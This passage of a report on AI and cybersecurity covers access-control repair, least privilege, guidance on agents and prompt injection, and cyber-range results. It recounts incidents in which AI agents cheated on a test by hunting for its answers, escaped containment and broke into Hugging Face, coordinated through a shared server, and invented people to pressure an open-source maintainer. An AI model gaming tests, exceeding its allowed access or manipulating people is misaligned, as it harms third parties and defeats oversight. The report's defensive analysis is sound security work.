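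The main test used VAmPI, an application with deliberate flaws:

| Defence | Attacks blocked | Legitimate requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 0% |
| Conventional web application firewall | 40% | 25% |
| One language model judging every request | 83% | 7.9% |
| BACGUARD's rules, with a model for unclear cases | 100% | 0% |

The perfect score comes from 150 attacks, but these were only five scenarios repeated 30 times each. Another comparison covered all six applications in the study but only 14 scenarios. BACGUARD also blocked five unauthorised requests on a seventh application that was not used to develop it, though all five went to the same route.

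In that comparison, the fixed rules alone stopped 13 of the 14 attacks. An ordinary policy engine given the same facts made the same decisions as the rules, so most of the benefit came from looking up the true owner and very little from the language model. When a tenth of the requests went to the model, those requests typically took about two seconds, and the system's capacity fell from 232 requests a second to 42.

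BACGUARD let through all 1,732 legitimate requests in a larger test. The true error rate could still be as high as 0.22 per cent, which would mean 220 wrongly blocked requests a day on a service that receives 100,000. A script generated the traffic, so it probably contained few of the unusual requests that real customers make.

Shared records are the main difficulty. In a test with complicated sharing, a rule that admitted only owners blocked three of five legitimate requests. At the invoicing firm, such a rule would lock out every accountant. BACGUARD therefore also reads the tables that record sharing. When it can't interpret them, it can leave the decision to the application, although the proxy is there because the application's own checks can't be relied on. In its rules-only mode, it lets through requests for routes it doesn't recognise unless the operator changes that setting.

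The first round of attacks on BACGUARD revealed two ways to bypass it, both using requests that the proxy and the application interpreted differently. After a fix, none of 180 further attempts succeeded. Installing such a proxy also creates a new principal with read access to much of the company's database. The proxy could still be a good temporary measure while developers repair the application's code.

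### How well do models write the repair?

In October 2026, Liu and colleagues tested whether models could repair 46 disclosed access-control flaws from six open-source applications. The models received a description of each flaw and how an attacker could exploit it. A repair counted only if it stopped the attack and still let legitimate users do their work.

| Set-up | Flaws repaired |
|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 79% |
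| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 77% |
| Eight models, one answer each (average) | 38% |
| The same eight, with error messages when a patch would not apply | 51% |
| The same eight, also able to open any file | 66% |

In the one-answer test, more than a third of the patches didn't apply, often because the model had miscounted lines. Opus 4.8 repaired 30 per cent of the flaws in one answer and 75 per cent with both kinds of help. Access to other files helped because applications have their own conventions. In one case, a model checked whether an account was marked "disabled", but the application recorded whether it was "active", in a file the model hadn't received.

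Of the 810 patches that applied but failed, 588 kept the application working but left the attack possible. Another 169 stopped the attack but broke something for legitimate users, and the other 53 failed in both ways. A team that runs only its ordinary tests would therefore accept most of the failed patches. It also needs a test that attempts the attack, such as a request from the second customer's account.

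The most common fault was a wrong policy, which affected 23 per cent of the patches that applied. Only 6 per cent put the check in the wrong place. Models were generally better at placing a check than at deciding whom it should admit, so a written policy would probably help them more than a pointer to the faulty line.

Five of the 46 official patches, written by human maintainers, also failed at least one of the same tests. Some models did better than the maintainers, and several protected InLong's overlooked deletion function without being asked, which is how Liu and colleagues discovered that it was vulnerable. Many of the flaws became public around 2022, so the models may have seen the official patches in training, although the models' own patches rarely matched them. Claude Code repaired between 72 and 85 per cent of the flaws across its three runs.

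### Repairing the export role

The export job's role allows 40 actions, but the job regularly uses only 6. One of the other 34 leads to the deployment program. The firm can remove that permission today, but it then has to prevent excess permissions from coming back.

The nightly export and the January archive share a role, so the export has the archive's permissions all year. Each should have its own account. For the nightly export, the firm can collect several weeks of logs and write a policy that allows only the actions that appear in them. The policy should also limit which resources those actions apply to, since a job that writes files to one folder doesn't need write access to all of them.

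Next, an administrator sets a permission ceiling on both roles that prevents them from changing code, creating accounts or taking on other roles. The ceiling grants no permissions, but it still blocks the most dangerous ones if an engineer hurriedly widens a role to fix a failed export. This works only if the same engineer can't also raise the ceiling.

The archive's permissions can be temporary. If somebody approves them for one day in January, an intruder who arrives in March can't use them. The approval has to come from outside the job, because an intruder who controlled the job could otherwise approve their own request.

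Finally, the firm removes the database password from the job's settings file. Anyone who finds a copy of that file in an old backup can use the password until somebody changes it. Instead, the cloud platform can issue the running job a credential that expires after an hour. An intruder inside the job could still obtain new credentials, so this protects against copied files more than against a live break-in.

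Supposing the archive needs four actions, the result would be:

| | Old shared role | Nightly export | January archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions allowed | 40 | 6 | 4 |
| Storage within reach | All folders | Export folder | Archive folder |
| When it works | Always | Always | One approved day |
| Database login | Stored password | Expires after an hour | Expires after an hour |
| Can change the deployment program | Yes | No | No |

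### What usage logs leave out

A policy based on logs forbids any action that hasn't happened recently. An action that occurs once a year, on a random date, has a 90/365 or roughly 25 per cent chance of appearing in a 90-day log. If a role has five such actions, and their dates are independent, the chance that the log contains all five is about one in a thousand. The firm may never have restored its database from a backup, so it would discover that missing permission during an emergency.

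A policy built from logs can also allow too much. Logs record both proper and improper use, so if an intruder or a careless script has used a permission, the new policy will keep it. API rules derived from observed requests, including those BACGUARD can produce, have the same weakness.

Reading the code, as PrivLess does, reveals calls that nobody has yet triggered, and the people who run the job may remember the yearly tasks. The firm can combine all three sources, then trial the new policy in a mode that records what it would have refused but still allows it. For recovery work, temporary elevation is better than deleting the permission, because staff can get it back within minutes.

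### AI agents as principals

The export job does the same few things every night, but an AI agent told to "sort out the overdue invoices" might read invoices, email customers or change payment dates. The engineer who sets up the agent can't list every action in advance, so they may be tempted to allow everything.

In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain published the guidance *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. In one of its hypothetical cases, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only once. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, then uses the agent to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent performed every action. Security engineers call such an agent a confused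 deputy, meaning a program that someone with less authority tricks into misusing its own authority.

The agencies want organisations to treat each agent as a separate principal, with its own keys and the fewest permissions its task allows. Their other recommendations include:

- keeping a register of approved agents and refusing any that isn't on it;
- issuing credentials for privileged actions only when an agent needs them;
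- checking authorisation centrally at each request, since a decision made at start-up may be out of date;
- preventing agents from changing their own permissions;
- letting the system's designers or operators, and never the agent, decide which actions need human approval.

The agencies also advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Most of their recommendations apply the principles of 1975 to AI agents. The agencies cite no experiments that measure how much each recommendation helps.

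*Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, explains why limits on an agent's access should be enforced outside the model. An email or web page can contain hidden instructions that the agent mistakes for its user's, an attack known as prompt injection. If the surrounding software blocks access to the payment system, the agent can't make a payment even if it tries to follow those instructions.

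The Forum also discusses the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. One proposal is never to give an agent all three. An agent that reads strangers' emails might then be unable to send any, making it safer but much less useful. Granting permissions for one task and revoking them afterwards causes similar problems for recurring work, such as updating a calendar every day. The Forum treats this as an open research problem.

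An agent that searches for security flaws can easily have the whole trifecta: it reads the company's private code, it reads outside libraries and bug reports that strangers wrote, and it may have an internet connection. NCSC New Zealand's *Frontier AI* (2026) recommends running the agent in a sandbox under its own service account, with only the permissions it needs, and ideally only in a test or development environment.

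Because that last precaution limits the scanner to the test copy, it will miss an export role that somebody widened by hand in the live system. The firm could give the scanner a second role that reads the live system's settings but not its stored files, database records or passwords. Calling the role "read-only" isn't enough, because a read-only role may still be able to read every invoice. An ordinary program could deliver the scanner's reports, so the scanner doesn't need an open internet connection.

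### What governments advise

Australia, Singapore and New Zealand published advice on frontier AI in April 2026. The Australian Signals Directorate's first advice, on 9 April, covered network exposure, daily patching and layered security. In July, it published *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks*, which added minimum privileges for the accounts behind internet-facing services.

The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* (2026) was more explicit about permissions from the start, listing them among its immediate measures. NCSC New Zealand's early advice, *The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence* (2026), was brief. In June, NCSC New Zealand's *Cyber readiness in the Frontier AI era* (2026) directed government agencies to ten existing minimum standards and told them they don't need the most advanced models to stay protected.

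| Measure | Australia | Singapore | New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | For accounts that internet-facing services use | For staff, service accounts and APIs | One of the ten minimum standards |
| Unused access | Remove unnecessary internet-facing services | Revoke dormant accounts and unused service accounts | Disable unused services and accounts |
| Inventory | Identify internet-facing services every day | Keep a current list of all systems | Identify systems and which of them face the internet |
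| AI that scans for flaws | Use it under human supervision | Use it for continuous scanning | Restrict its account and run it in a sandbox |

Following Singapore's advice on dormant accounts would have blocked the way into McHire. But none of the three governments' main documents explains how to check who owns a record, even though failing to check this is first on OWASP's list of API risks. A company could therefore follow all the advice in the table and still have the same flaw as the firm's invoice route.

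The agreement between the three governments is weaker evidence than it would be if each had written its advice independently. New Zealand adapted its June advisory from Australian policy advice, and both countries helped write the guidance on agents. Four of Singapore's five headings for longer-term measures closely match the list Australia published six days earlier.

The evidence for individual measures varies a good deal:

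| Measure | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Ownership checks at the data | The logic of the query, and one hardened application on which AuthProbe found nothing |
| Testing with two identities | A vulnerable and a hardened version of one small API |
| Blocking at run time | Small tests on seven applications |
| Removing unneeded permissions | Analysis of what an intruder could reach, and PrivLess's trials of whether programs still work |
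| Network segmentation | Tests in which models often failed to progress |
| Rate limits, short-lived credentials, temporary elevation, registers of agents | General principle and arithmetic |

The tests of segmentation come from AISI, and the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) cited them in an update on 30 April. For the other measures, the governments mostly rely on long experience with human attackers. That is reasonable, because neither a model nor a person can use a permission that doesn't exist. But none of these studies compared how many flaws a frontier model found in the same application before and after a redesign, so nobody can say which measure a small firm should pay for first.

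A firm can at least test whether its own measures work. In its July guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate recommends verifying that least privilege and segmentation are effective, not just configured. An engineer at the invoicing firm could log in to a staging copy as the repaired export role and try to replace the deployment program's code. If the attempt succeeds, the role has regained a permission or the ceiling doesn't apply. The test takes seconds, so the firm could run it after every change to the role.

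## What have models done against whole networks and live systems?

Researchers measure how far an intruder could get through a network with a cyber range, a simulated network of machines and accounts with weaknesses built in. In AISI's ranges, the agent starts with access to the network, as if somebody had already broken in, and has to reach a distant target. AISI counts how many steps of the planned attack path the agent completes.

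In an older kind of test, called capture the flag, the model has to exploit a weakness in a system to read a hidden piece of text. This tests one skill at a time. In a cyber range, the model also has to notice that a password from one machine might work on another, keep track of what it has already tried, and recover from dead ends.

### A corporate network in 32 steps

AISI's main range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four subnets (separate sections). The attack path has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full control of the network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them.

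AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps across all ten, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. The seven failed attempts must have averaged about 18 steps, more than half the range. Mythos Preview also solved 73 per cent of AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks.

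OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon did about as well. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported the model's first result as 2 completions in 10 attempts, but AISI later reported 3. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts.

Ten attempts are too few for exact comparisons. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 7 to 65 per cent, and six with 26 to 88 per cent, so luck may explain some of the difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview.

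By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on the range, ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. Models that anyone can download were some months behind. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which came out nearly seven months earlier. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether models stall like this because they lack the skill for the next step or because they can't sustain a long plan. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test, placed another open model, Kimi K3, well below the newest frontier models on the same network.

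### More computing, more steps

AISI let each run use up to 100 million tokens, which cost about $85 for Opus 4.6. Models completed more steps as they used more tokens. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit, and AISI expects it would have gone further with a larger budget. Recent models benefit more from extra tokens than older ones do.

A failed run is therefore weak evidence that a model can't complete an attack, because the model might succeed with a larger budget or a more capable harness than AISI's fairly simple one.

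### The industrial network

AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system. It has an office part, with ordinary computers, and an industrial part. Companies often separate the two so that an intruder in the office network can't reach the machinery.

No model could finish Cooling Tower in April. AISI noted that Mythos Preview got stuck in the office part, so its failure is little evidence that this separation works or that the industrial equipment behind it is secure. The newer version of Mythos Preview completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts in May, shortly after the Australian Signals Directorate had cited AISI's tests in its advice on segmentation.

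These results don't show that segmentation is useless. Measuring its effect would require running the same model on two copies of a network, with and without the boundary. The Cooling Tower attempts show only that a model can sometimes find a route through a network designed to have one.

### Adding defenders

AISI's ranges have no active defenders or defensive tools, and agents are not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access. The range was still undefended when AISI tested the open models in July. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that evaluations should include environments with active defenders.

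In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) first ran an attacking agent on undefended ranges, where it achieved between 41 and 100 per cent of its objectives. They then added AI agents that tightened the machines' settings and responded to the intruder. On two networks, of 6 and 30 machines, the best defensive arrangement cut the attacker's success from 100 per cent to zero. On a military intelligence scenario, the attacker went from controlling all 16 machines to controlling none. On a corporate one, it progressed a third as fast and gained control of 45 per cent fewer machines.

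In one arrangement, a single defending agent had full control of every machine. That makes it easy to apply one policy everywhere, but an attacker who took over the defender would control the whole network.

In one failed defense, a smaller model noticed the intruder ten times faster than the frontier model had, and removed malicious software that the frontier model had left in place. But it never changed the stolen passwords, so the intruder could still use them, and it locked itself out of the system. The attacker took over 11 of 13 machines, the same number as with no defender.

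The team's results probably overstate somewhat how well the defence works. The sessions on the 6-machine and 30-machine networks lasted only an hour, and a real attacker could take longer. Also, most of the researchers work for a robot-security company or for the firm that supplied the military and corporate scenarios.

*CyberPersistBench* (2026) tests whether an agent that has already broken into a system can keep its access. No agent defends the system, so the test isolates the effect of ordinary security settings. Each agent attempted 128 tasks with the system's built-in controls off and again with them on, with three tries per task in each setting. Switching the controls on lowered success rates by between 13.3 and 29.7 percentage points, leaving them between 5.5 and 13.3 per cent. When a control blocked a command, the agents often treated the refusal as an ordinary error and repeated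 the command with small changes instead of looking for another way. This weakness may not last, since a model that learns to recognise a refusal could try a different approach.

Agents can already get past some defences. In *AgentCyberRange* (2026), frontier models moved through internal networks like those of a company and altered their attack code until a machine's protection no longer stopped it.

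### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its forthcoming Astra model. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI later confirmed GPT-6 Astra had reached that level. By OpenAI's definition, a model at this level can find unknown vulnerabilities and exploit them across several well-protected systems without a person directing each step.

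In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular describes tests it ran with OpenAI. Astra's average success rate on long, multi-stage attacks was 59 per cent, compared with 27 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra completed 9 of the 10 scenarios at least once. In another test, on real software and devices with no planted flaws, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

But Astra was no better at evading detection, with a success rate of 52 per cent against 51 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the hardest challenges on real systems, and Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. These results are consistent with OpenAI's rating, because "well-protected" is a lower bar than "fully hardened", but they suggest that careful defences still stop the models Irregular tested. They also suggest that monitoring has kept more of its value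 than relying on attackers not to find a flaw.

### How OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described the intrusion. The company knew by then that an AI agent system was responsible, but not whose it was. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its models on 20 July.

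According to OpenAI's technical report, its agents were taking ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can write code that exploits a vulnerability. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it includes in customers' versions. An unreleased research model, trained to be persistent, did most of what followed, and GPT-5.6 Sol did some. Trying to cheat, the agents guessed that Hugging Face might store the answers and went to look for them.

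Some of the tasks may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other were among those 198.

The agents had no direct internet connection, but they could reach an internal server that supplied software packages and was itself connected to the internet. OpenAI had given the test runs a shared credential for this server. In May, agents began using the server to leave each other notes. In late June they exploited a flaw to gain administrator control of it, and on 4 July they overloaded it. OpenAI took the server offline, removed the shared credential from new runs, blocked the flaw and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. The next day, agents reached the internet through a different, previously unknown flaw in the same software.

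On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and shared them with the other agents. The next day, agents uploaded a malicious dataset. When Hugging Face's machines processed it, the machines leaked some of the company's own credentials, and the agents soon ran commands on those machines. Within 13 hours of the first command, they had administrator-level access in several clusters.

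They eventually ran code on 41 processing machines and copied four private code repositories and some internal data. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets.

### What let the intrusion spread

Most of the weaknesses that the agents used are familiar from the invoicing firm.

| Weakness | What the agents gained | What would probably have contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Test runs shared one credential for the package server | A way to exchange discoveries | A separate, read-only credential for each run |
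| The package server could connect to the internet | A way out of the test | Packages loaded in advance, with no outward connection |
| Users' credentials were in public files | The ability to upload data as those users | Short-lived credentials, and revoking any that leak |
| Machines that processed strangers' files held production credentials | The first of Hugging Face's own credentials | Processing such files where there is nothing to steal |
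| A processing machine's account could read the secret of a tool that manages cluster access | A route into other clusters | Removing that permission |
| One shared credential had full administrator rights | Control far beyond one machine | Separate, limited credentials for each task |
| An outside machine could join the private network with stolen credentials | A way around the network limits on private code | Approving each new device |

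The detail about the shared administrator credential comes from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, which summarises a later report by Hugging Face. Nobody has rerun the intrusion with these controls in place, so the last column is a judgement.

However, the incident allows one good comparison, between two agents with similar abilities on the same kind of processing machine. Each went as far as its permissions allowed. A GPT-5.6 agent obtained the temporary credentials of one of Hugging Face's servers, which let it read about that server and the program running there. The system refused when the agent tried to list the rest of the cluster or read stored secrets. The research model got much further because it used an account with permission to read the access tool's secret.

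Both companies were also slow to stop the activity. An OpenAI monitoring tool had raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to the test and noticed that the agents were using the package server, but the on-call team advised that the test could continue. OpenAI says its current monitoring, which reads the reasoning that models write out as they work, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. At Hugging Face, the intruder spread over a weekend, and the company has since arranged for serious alerts to reach someone within minutes on any day.

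Cleaning up was also difficult. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found key material that earlier agents had left in a part of the package server anyone could read, and used it to regain administrator access. RAND similarly saw one AI model build on another model's progress against the same target. If an organisation removes an intruder but leaves the keys in place, the next intruder may therefore start much further along the attack path.

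### Boundaries that existed only in the instructions

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The models had been told in their prompts that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the tests to the internet. Anthropic criticised the models for discounting evidence that the environment was real. In design terms, the trust boundary existed only as a sentence in a prompt, and the network did not enforce it.

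AISI had a similar problem with an open connection it provided on purpose. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a security challenge in July 2026. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

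AISI had enabled internet access so that agents could download tools, and hadn't told them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it had to go outside the challenge to solve it. But agents also went outside in runs where they had the instructions they needed. OpenAI reports, in its account of GPT-5.6 Sol's part, that AISI judged these actions unnecessary for completing the task.

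The activity began on 25 July. AISI's monitoring detected it on 28 July, and staff contained it within about an hour. No agent tried to break out of the virtual machines that separated it from AISI's other systems. This is mildly reassuring about the isolation, though agents with an open internet connection had less reason to test it.

### Were the basics missing, or do agents find paths nobody planned for?

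The evidence strongly suggests that basic security measures were missing. Shared credentials, excess permissions and secrets stored beside untrusted files all violate principles that Saltzer and Schroeder published in 1975. The agents that broke out of a container on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July used a Linux flaw that was already public. OpenAI's report describes Hugging Face's production environment as "hardened", which is hard to reconcile with several systems sharing an administrator credential.

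But the agents also found several flaws that nobody knew about, and patching can't prevent the use of an unknown flaw. They used a package server as a noticeboard, a risk its designers had presumably never considered. The five-step path on AISI's own cloud platform was also unexpected.

The events of early July are the best evidence for this second explanation. OpenAI found a path and closed it properly, but lost control again within a day or so of restarting the tests. It had dealt with the credential and the flaw that the agents had used, but they could still reach a complicated server that was connected to the internet. If that server had been unable to connect to anything outside, the second flaw would not have let the agents out that way, even if nobody had known about it in advance.

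So the two explanations are more compatible than they first appear. A defender can't list every path an attacker might take, but can often limit what the attacker reaches by taking one. Unlike a list of known holes to close, rules about what a machine can reach and what its credentials can open still work when the attacker does something unexpected.

Even good limits may fail, and a large number of agents makes this more likely. Suppose three independent controls each stop nine attempts in ten. A single attempt then has a 0.1³ chance, or one in a thousand, of getting past all three. If one agent tries from each of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

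1 − 0.999⁸⁹⁸ ≈ 0.59, or 59 per cent

That agent can then post its method for the others, as OpenAI's agents did. OpenAI now wants several independent controls for each security objective, and plans to test them regularly by having its own models attack its research systems. The calculation suggests that OpenAI also needs to limit how many attempts it allows before somebody investigates. An alert that stops every run after the first hundred attempts would reduce the 59 per cent to about 10 per cent.

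## What does such a search cost, and does it favour attackers or defenders?

Making hundreds of attempts is practical only if each one is cheap. Published costs for models' searches and attacks range from about $1 to $10,000, partly because the figures cover different things.

The cost figures for defenders' searches come from ABSENTIA, the British government's exercise and AISI's cloud project. For attacks, AISI has priced runs on its simulated networks, and *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports AISI's latest figure. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI measured the cost of having an open-weight model, which anyone can download, build an attack on the Firefox browser. Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues at the Bank for International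 Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, estimated the price of a complete attack in *A Mythos moment?* (2026).

| Unit | Task | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| Repository | ABSENTIA audits the median application | $44 |
| Finding | British government teams search public code | About £32 |
| Attack path | A model finds the five-step path on AISI's cloud platform | Under £150 |
| Attempted intrusion | A model attacks AISI's simulated company network | $1.19 to $85 |
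| Successful intrusion | Kimi K3.1 Pro takes over a newer simulated network | About $42 |
| Working exploit | GLM-5.3 builds an attack on Firefox | About $1,000 |
| Complete attack (estimate) | A model uses 100 million tokens | $50 to $10,000 |

The estimate in the last row looks too high for most models. Aldasoro and colleagues put the cost at $5,000 to $10,000 for Mythos Preview, about a fifth of that for models such as Opus 4.8, and as little as $50 to $100 for the cheapest. But AISI calculated that a run of the same length cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and the estimate for Opus 4.8 is 12 to 24 times that amount. One likely reason is that an agent sends its earlier work back to the model at every step, and providers charge much less for text they have already processed.

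A low price per attempt is no bargain if the attempts fail:

expected cost per success = cost per attempt ÷ chance of success

The $1.19 in the table is for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which got less far through the network than Sonnet 4.5, an older model that was not at the frontier. But on short tasks that DeepSeek V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 both always solved, AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents a task, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5.

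Kimi K3.1 Pro completed one network in three of ten attempts. If the $42 excludes the seven failures, and those cost as much as the successes, each success cost an average of $42 ÷ 0.3 = $140, which is still less than most companies would pay a security consultant for a morning's work.

### The cost of people's time

Defenders usually spend far more on people than on tokens. Suppose an engineer who costs $100 an hour takes half an hour to check each report. ABSENTIA produced an average of 77 reports per application, about half of them right, so the cost per real flaw would be roughly:

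($44 + 77 × 0.5 × $100) ÷ 38.5 ≈ $101

Tokens account for just over a dollar of that. Now suppose another model costs six times as much to run and finds the same flaws, but 80 per cent of its reports are right. The engineer has only 48 reports to check, and the cost per real flaw falls:

($264 + 48 × 0.5 × $100) ÷ 38.5 ≈ $69

A company that chooses the cheapest model may therefore pay more overall. The hourly rate and checking time are guesses, but tokens would remain a small part of the total cost with almost any realistic figures.

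Okta, which makes login software, learned how much of people's time such a search takes. *Hunting Vulnerabilities Using Frontier Models*, by Guillardoy and Nickels, describes how the company used Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 Cyber Preview to scan millions of lines of code over several months. Its engineers built a harness from scratch, then ran four different sequences of agents over hundreds of repositories with both models, knowing that this would produce duplicates and probably more false alarms.

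Triaging, reproducing and reporting the flaws took "a major effort" over many weeks. Agents did some of the triage, but people checked the agents' verdicts and personally handled every finding that might need a public CVE entry. Okta doesn't give its costs or the number of flaws it found, so its cost per flaw can't be compared with the others.

An attacker can skip most of this work. If they have 77 possible ways into a system, they can try them all and see which ones work, though each failed attempt may set off an alarm.

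### The small models that found Mythos's bugs

If a cheap model in a good harness can match an expensive one, restricting access to the best models does little to hold attackers back, and defenders don't need to wait for access. Stanislav Fort, founder of the security company AISLE, made this case in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, within days of Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in April 2026. He argues that a company's advantage comes from the system around the model and the expertise built into that system.

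Fort took flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos and gave the relevant code to eight smaller models. Each got a single request, with some background and no tools. All eight spotted one of the flaws, a buffer overflow in the FreeBSD operating system, in which the program copied more data into a piece of memory than would fit. The smallest model used only 3.6 billion of its parameters at a time and cost 11 cents per million tokens.

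The second flaw, in the related operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and much subtler. The code compared two numbers in a way that gave the wrong answer when they were very far apart. Only one of the eight models, GPT-OSS-120b, recovered the whole chain of reasoning. Qwen3 32B, which had assessed the FreeBSD flaw perfectly, labelled the OpenBSD code "robust". Fort concludes that no single model is best at security work.

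Fort's test was easier than the search Mythos did. Fort showed the models code he already knew was flawed and asked them whether it had a flaw, whereas Mythos had to work out which of an operating system's enormous number of functions deserved attention. Some of Fort's prompts also contained hints, such as a suggestion to consider what happens when numbers wrap around. Fort acknowledges that his results are an upper bound on how the models would do in a fully autonomous scan.

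Fort replies that a good harness isolates code in much the same way. Anthropic's own harness ranks files by how exposed they are to attack before a model examines them closely, and AISLE's also narrows the search. A company using cheap models could also scan everything. Fort compares this to sending a thousand adequate detectives everywhere instead of one brilliant detective who has to guess where to look.

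This is a reasonable answer, but Fort's experiment didn't test it, and searching with many adequate models can produce many false reports. A reader, Chase Brower, gave one of the small models the repaired FreeBSD function, and it still reported a flaw. Fort then ran seven models on the repaired code, most of them three times. They wrongly reported a flaw in 13 of 19 runs, and only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time.

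A function that has just been repaired probably looks more suspicious than most, so the false alarm rate across ordinary functions should be lower. But even a 5 per cent rate would produce 5,000 false reports from 100,000 functions, which would take 2,500 hours to check at half an hour each. Fort takes the retest as further evidence that the harness matters, because something has to catch these mistakes. He has an interest in that conclusion, since AISLE builds such systems, but the company also has a record of more than 180 confirmed vulnerabilities in over 30 projects.

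### Do these results apply to design flaws?

Both of Fort's showcase flaws can make a program misuse its memory, and neither is a failure of access control. Software can often confirm memory errors automatically. Anthropic's harness runs the program with a tool that detects invalid uses of memory, so it can discard many reported flaws that don't trigger one. That tool can't detect authorisation flaws, because a server can send an invoice to the wrong customer without crashing.

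Isolating the relevant code is also harder for a design flaw. The FreeBSD overflow is visible in one function, whereas the ownership check that the invoice route lacks could have been almost anywhere in the program. An adequate model that sees only one part of the program therefore won't find the flaw.

| Evidence | Kind of flaw | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fort's tests | Memory errors | Small models often succeeded when given the code |
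| Epoch AI's attack | Browser flaws | An open-weight model succeeded with access to recent fixes |
| ABSENTIA | Access control | Auditing route by route raised known flaws found from 3 to 18 of 30 |
| Semgrep's harness | Access to other users' objects | GPT-5.5's F1 score rose from 20 to 61 per cent |
| Sola's identity test | Permissions across several systems | Opus 4.8's score rose from 0.58 to 0.78 with descriptions and examples |

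The last three rows support Fort's general argument better than his own experiment does. They compare the same model with and without help, on whole applications or live data, and the help makes a large difference. But they don't show that any cheap model is good enough. Most of the models in the Semgrep and Sola comparisons were strong, and harnesses can be tuned to a particular model, as FLINT was.

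In July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) took a position similar to Fort's. It advised that a good harness can matter as much as the model, and that mid-tier models in a capable harness can perform comparably to the best ones. It cited scores on CyberGym, a benchmark made up largely of memory errors, so the scores are weaker support for its advice on design flaws.

Microsoft's MDASH, one of the harnesses the directorate describes, uses more than 100 specialised agents to find possible flaws, debate them and prove that they are exploitable. It runs on frontier models, so its success would not show that mid-tier models are enough. The directorate consulted Microsoft, Anthropic, OpenAI and Cisco about the update, and its list includes harnesses from all four.

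### What experts add

Okta got its best results when experts worked with the agents, according to Guillardoy and Nickels. An engineer who knew the code could send an agent straight to a complicated login process instead of leaving it to search the repository without guidance. Agents often reported something that wasn't a vulnerability but was close to one, and an engineer who followed the lead sometimes found the real flaw nearby.

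Okta's harness made this easier by saving every step of every agent's work. If an engineer reading the record saw that an agent had noticed something interesting but hadn't pursued it, she could reopen the session at that point and tell the agent to follow up.

The models also regularly overrated the importance of their findings. One kind of mistake was to assume that outsiders could reach the code directly from the internet, when Okta had not configured it that way. The file didn't contain this fact, so even a model stronger than Mythos Preview, then one of the strongest in the world, could not have found it there. Opus 4.7's problem in the test on Airbnb's flaws was more avoidable, because it often judged a code change safe without opening any other files.

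Okta describes its experience but gives no counts of what the experts and the autonomous agents each found. The experts may have chosen the most promising parts of the code, which would make working with an agent look better than it is. Still, the account fits other evidence that models more often lack information about the system than knowledge of security.

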